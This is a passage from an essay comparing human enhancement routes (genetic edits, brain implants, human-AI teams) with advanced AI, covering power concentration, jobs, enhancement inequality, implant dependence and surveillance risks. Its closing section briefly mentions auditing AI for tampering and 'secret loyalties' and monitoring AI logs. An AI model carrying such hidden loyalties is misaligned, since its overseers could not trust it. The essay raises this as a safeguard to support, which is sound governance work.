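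Hänni thinks power would stay much more widely spread with enhanced people than with AI. They would grow up in different families, schools and countries, and no single laboratory would own them. They would also need clean air and food like everyone else, so they would have less reason than an AI to make the world unlivable. Laws would tend to protect enhanced and unenhanced people together. In his example, a law that stops people from cheating a gifted child's parents out of their property would also protect the Amish.

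He also expects people of average intelligence to remain employable for a long time, because enhanced people would be expensive to create and would cost about as much to feed as anyone else. The economic argument is that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. Suppose an enhanced engineer can complete 50 calculations or five reports in an hour, while an ordinary colleague can complete one calculation or one report. The engineer gives up ten calculations to write a report and the colleague gives up only one, so the engineer benefits from paying the colleague to write the reports.

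This is a good argument in a world without advanced AI. If software could write the reports for a few cents, the engineer wouldn't pay a person much more than that. Genetic enhancement will probably matter only if AI stalls or governments hold it back, so Hänni's assumption fits that route fairly well. It doesn't fit human-AI teams, which already have the software. Having a job also doesn't guarantee political influence, since many badly paid workers have little.

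### How a divide could last

Unequal access to enhancement could undo much of the spread of power that Hänni expects. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) predicts that technology billionaires would keep any merge with AI for themselves. Torres bases this partly on their gated communities and apocalypse bunkers, which are weak evidence about what they would sell. Companies often make more money by selling a product widely, and governments could cover the cost for people who can't afford it.

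How much a divide would matter also depends on the size of the gain. If enhanced children averaged 10 IQ points more than others, with the usual spread in both groups, the groups would still overlap heavily, and a random unenhanced child would outscore a random enhanced one about 32 per cent of the time. With a 50-point gain, that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time, and enhanced people could become something close to a separate class.

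Genetic advantages can also last for generations. If two people with a 50-point genetic gain have children, the additive model predicts that the children will inherit about the same gain on average, or about half of it if only one parent has it. Wealthy families could add newer edits in each generation, so subsidising the technology a generation late might leave everyone else permanently behind.

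A company that maintains an implant has power over its user. Second Sight, which made retinal implants for blind people, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them, leaving more than 350 users with devices that might fail without repair. An enhancement implant would create a similar dependence. If an employer paid for it and controlled the subscription, a worker who resigned could lose abilities she had come to rely on. A government could give implants only to officials it trusted.

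Totalitarian governments are the worst case. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that such governments have been vulnerable to changes of leader and to officials losing faith, and that new technology might help them last. If a government could require implants that read its officials' thoughts, it might detect disloyalty before anyone acted. Current devices can't do this reliably, but a dictator might tolerate the errors and dismiss or imprison everyone flagged, even if most were harmless. A court should reject such a scan. Even a useless scanner could frighten people into obedience if they believed it worked.

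This is another reason not to build safety monitoring into every implant, since a later government could use the monitoring to find its critics. A legal ban helps only while courts are independent, so the device itself should also limit what anyone can collect. For example, it could decode speech without storing the raw signals or sending them anywhere, and it could have a physical switch for turning off the radio. A government could still order a different design, but it would have to replace the implants already in people's heads.

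### Verdicts by route

Security research carries over to brain-computer interfaces and is urgent because people already depend on them. Developers should start with signed updates, checked training data and stimulation limits that software can't override. Privacy research also carries over, but the aim is now to protect a mind from inspection instead of making it easier to inspect. Research on concentrated power carries over to the question of who controls the software. Users need the right to keep a working implant, to refuse an update, and to switch maintenance companies or employers without losing their abilities.

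Security research only partly carries over to people enhanced by drugs or genetics. They have no decoder to attack, but someone could tamper with the data behind a polygenic score. Genetic privacy law matters more than brain-data law. Audits for secret loyalties are no longer useful, but research on exclusive access still applies. The best safeguard against a lasting divide is to make safe methods widely affordable from the start and to prevent any one government or company from deciding who gets them.

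Research on privacy, security and concentrated power carries over to human-AI teams. Developers still need to protect the AI from tampering and check it for secret loyalties, and no small group should have sole access to the strongest models. Monitoring the AI also exposes its user, because the logs may contain private plans, worries and half-formed ideas. Investigators should need a specific reason to read one person's records, even when automated checks cover everyone's.
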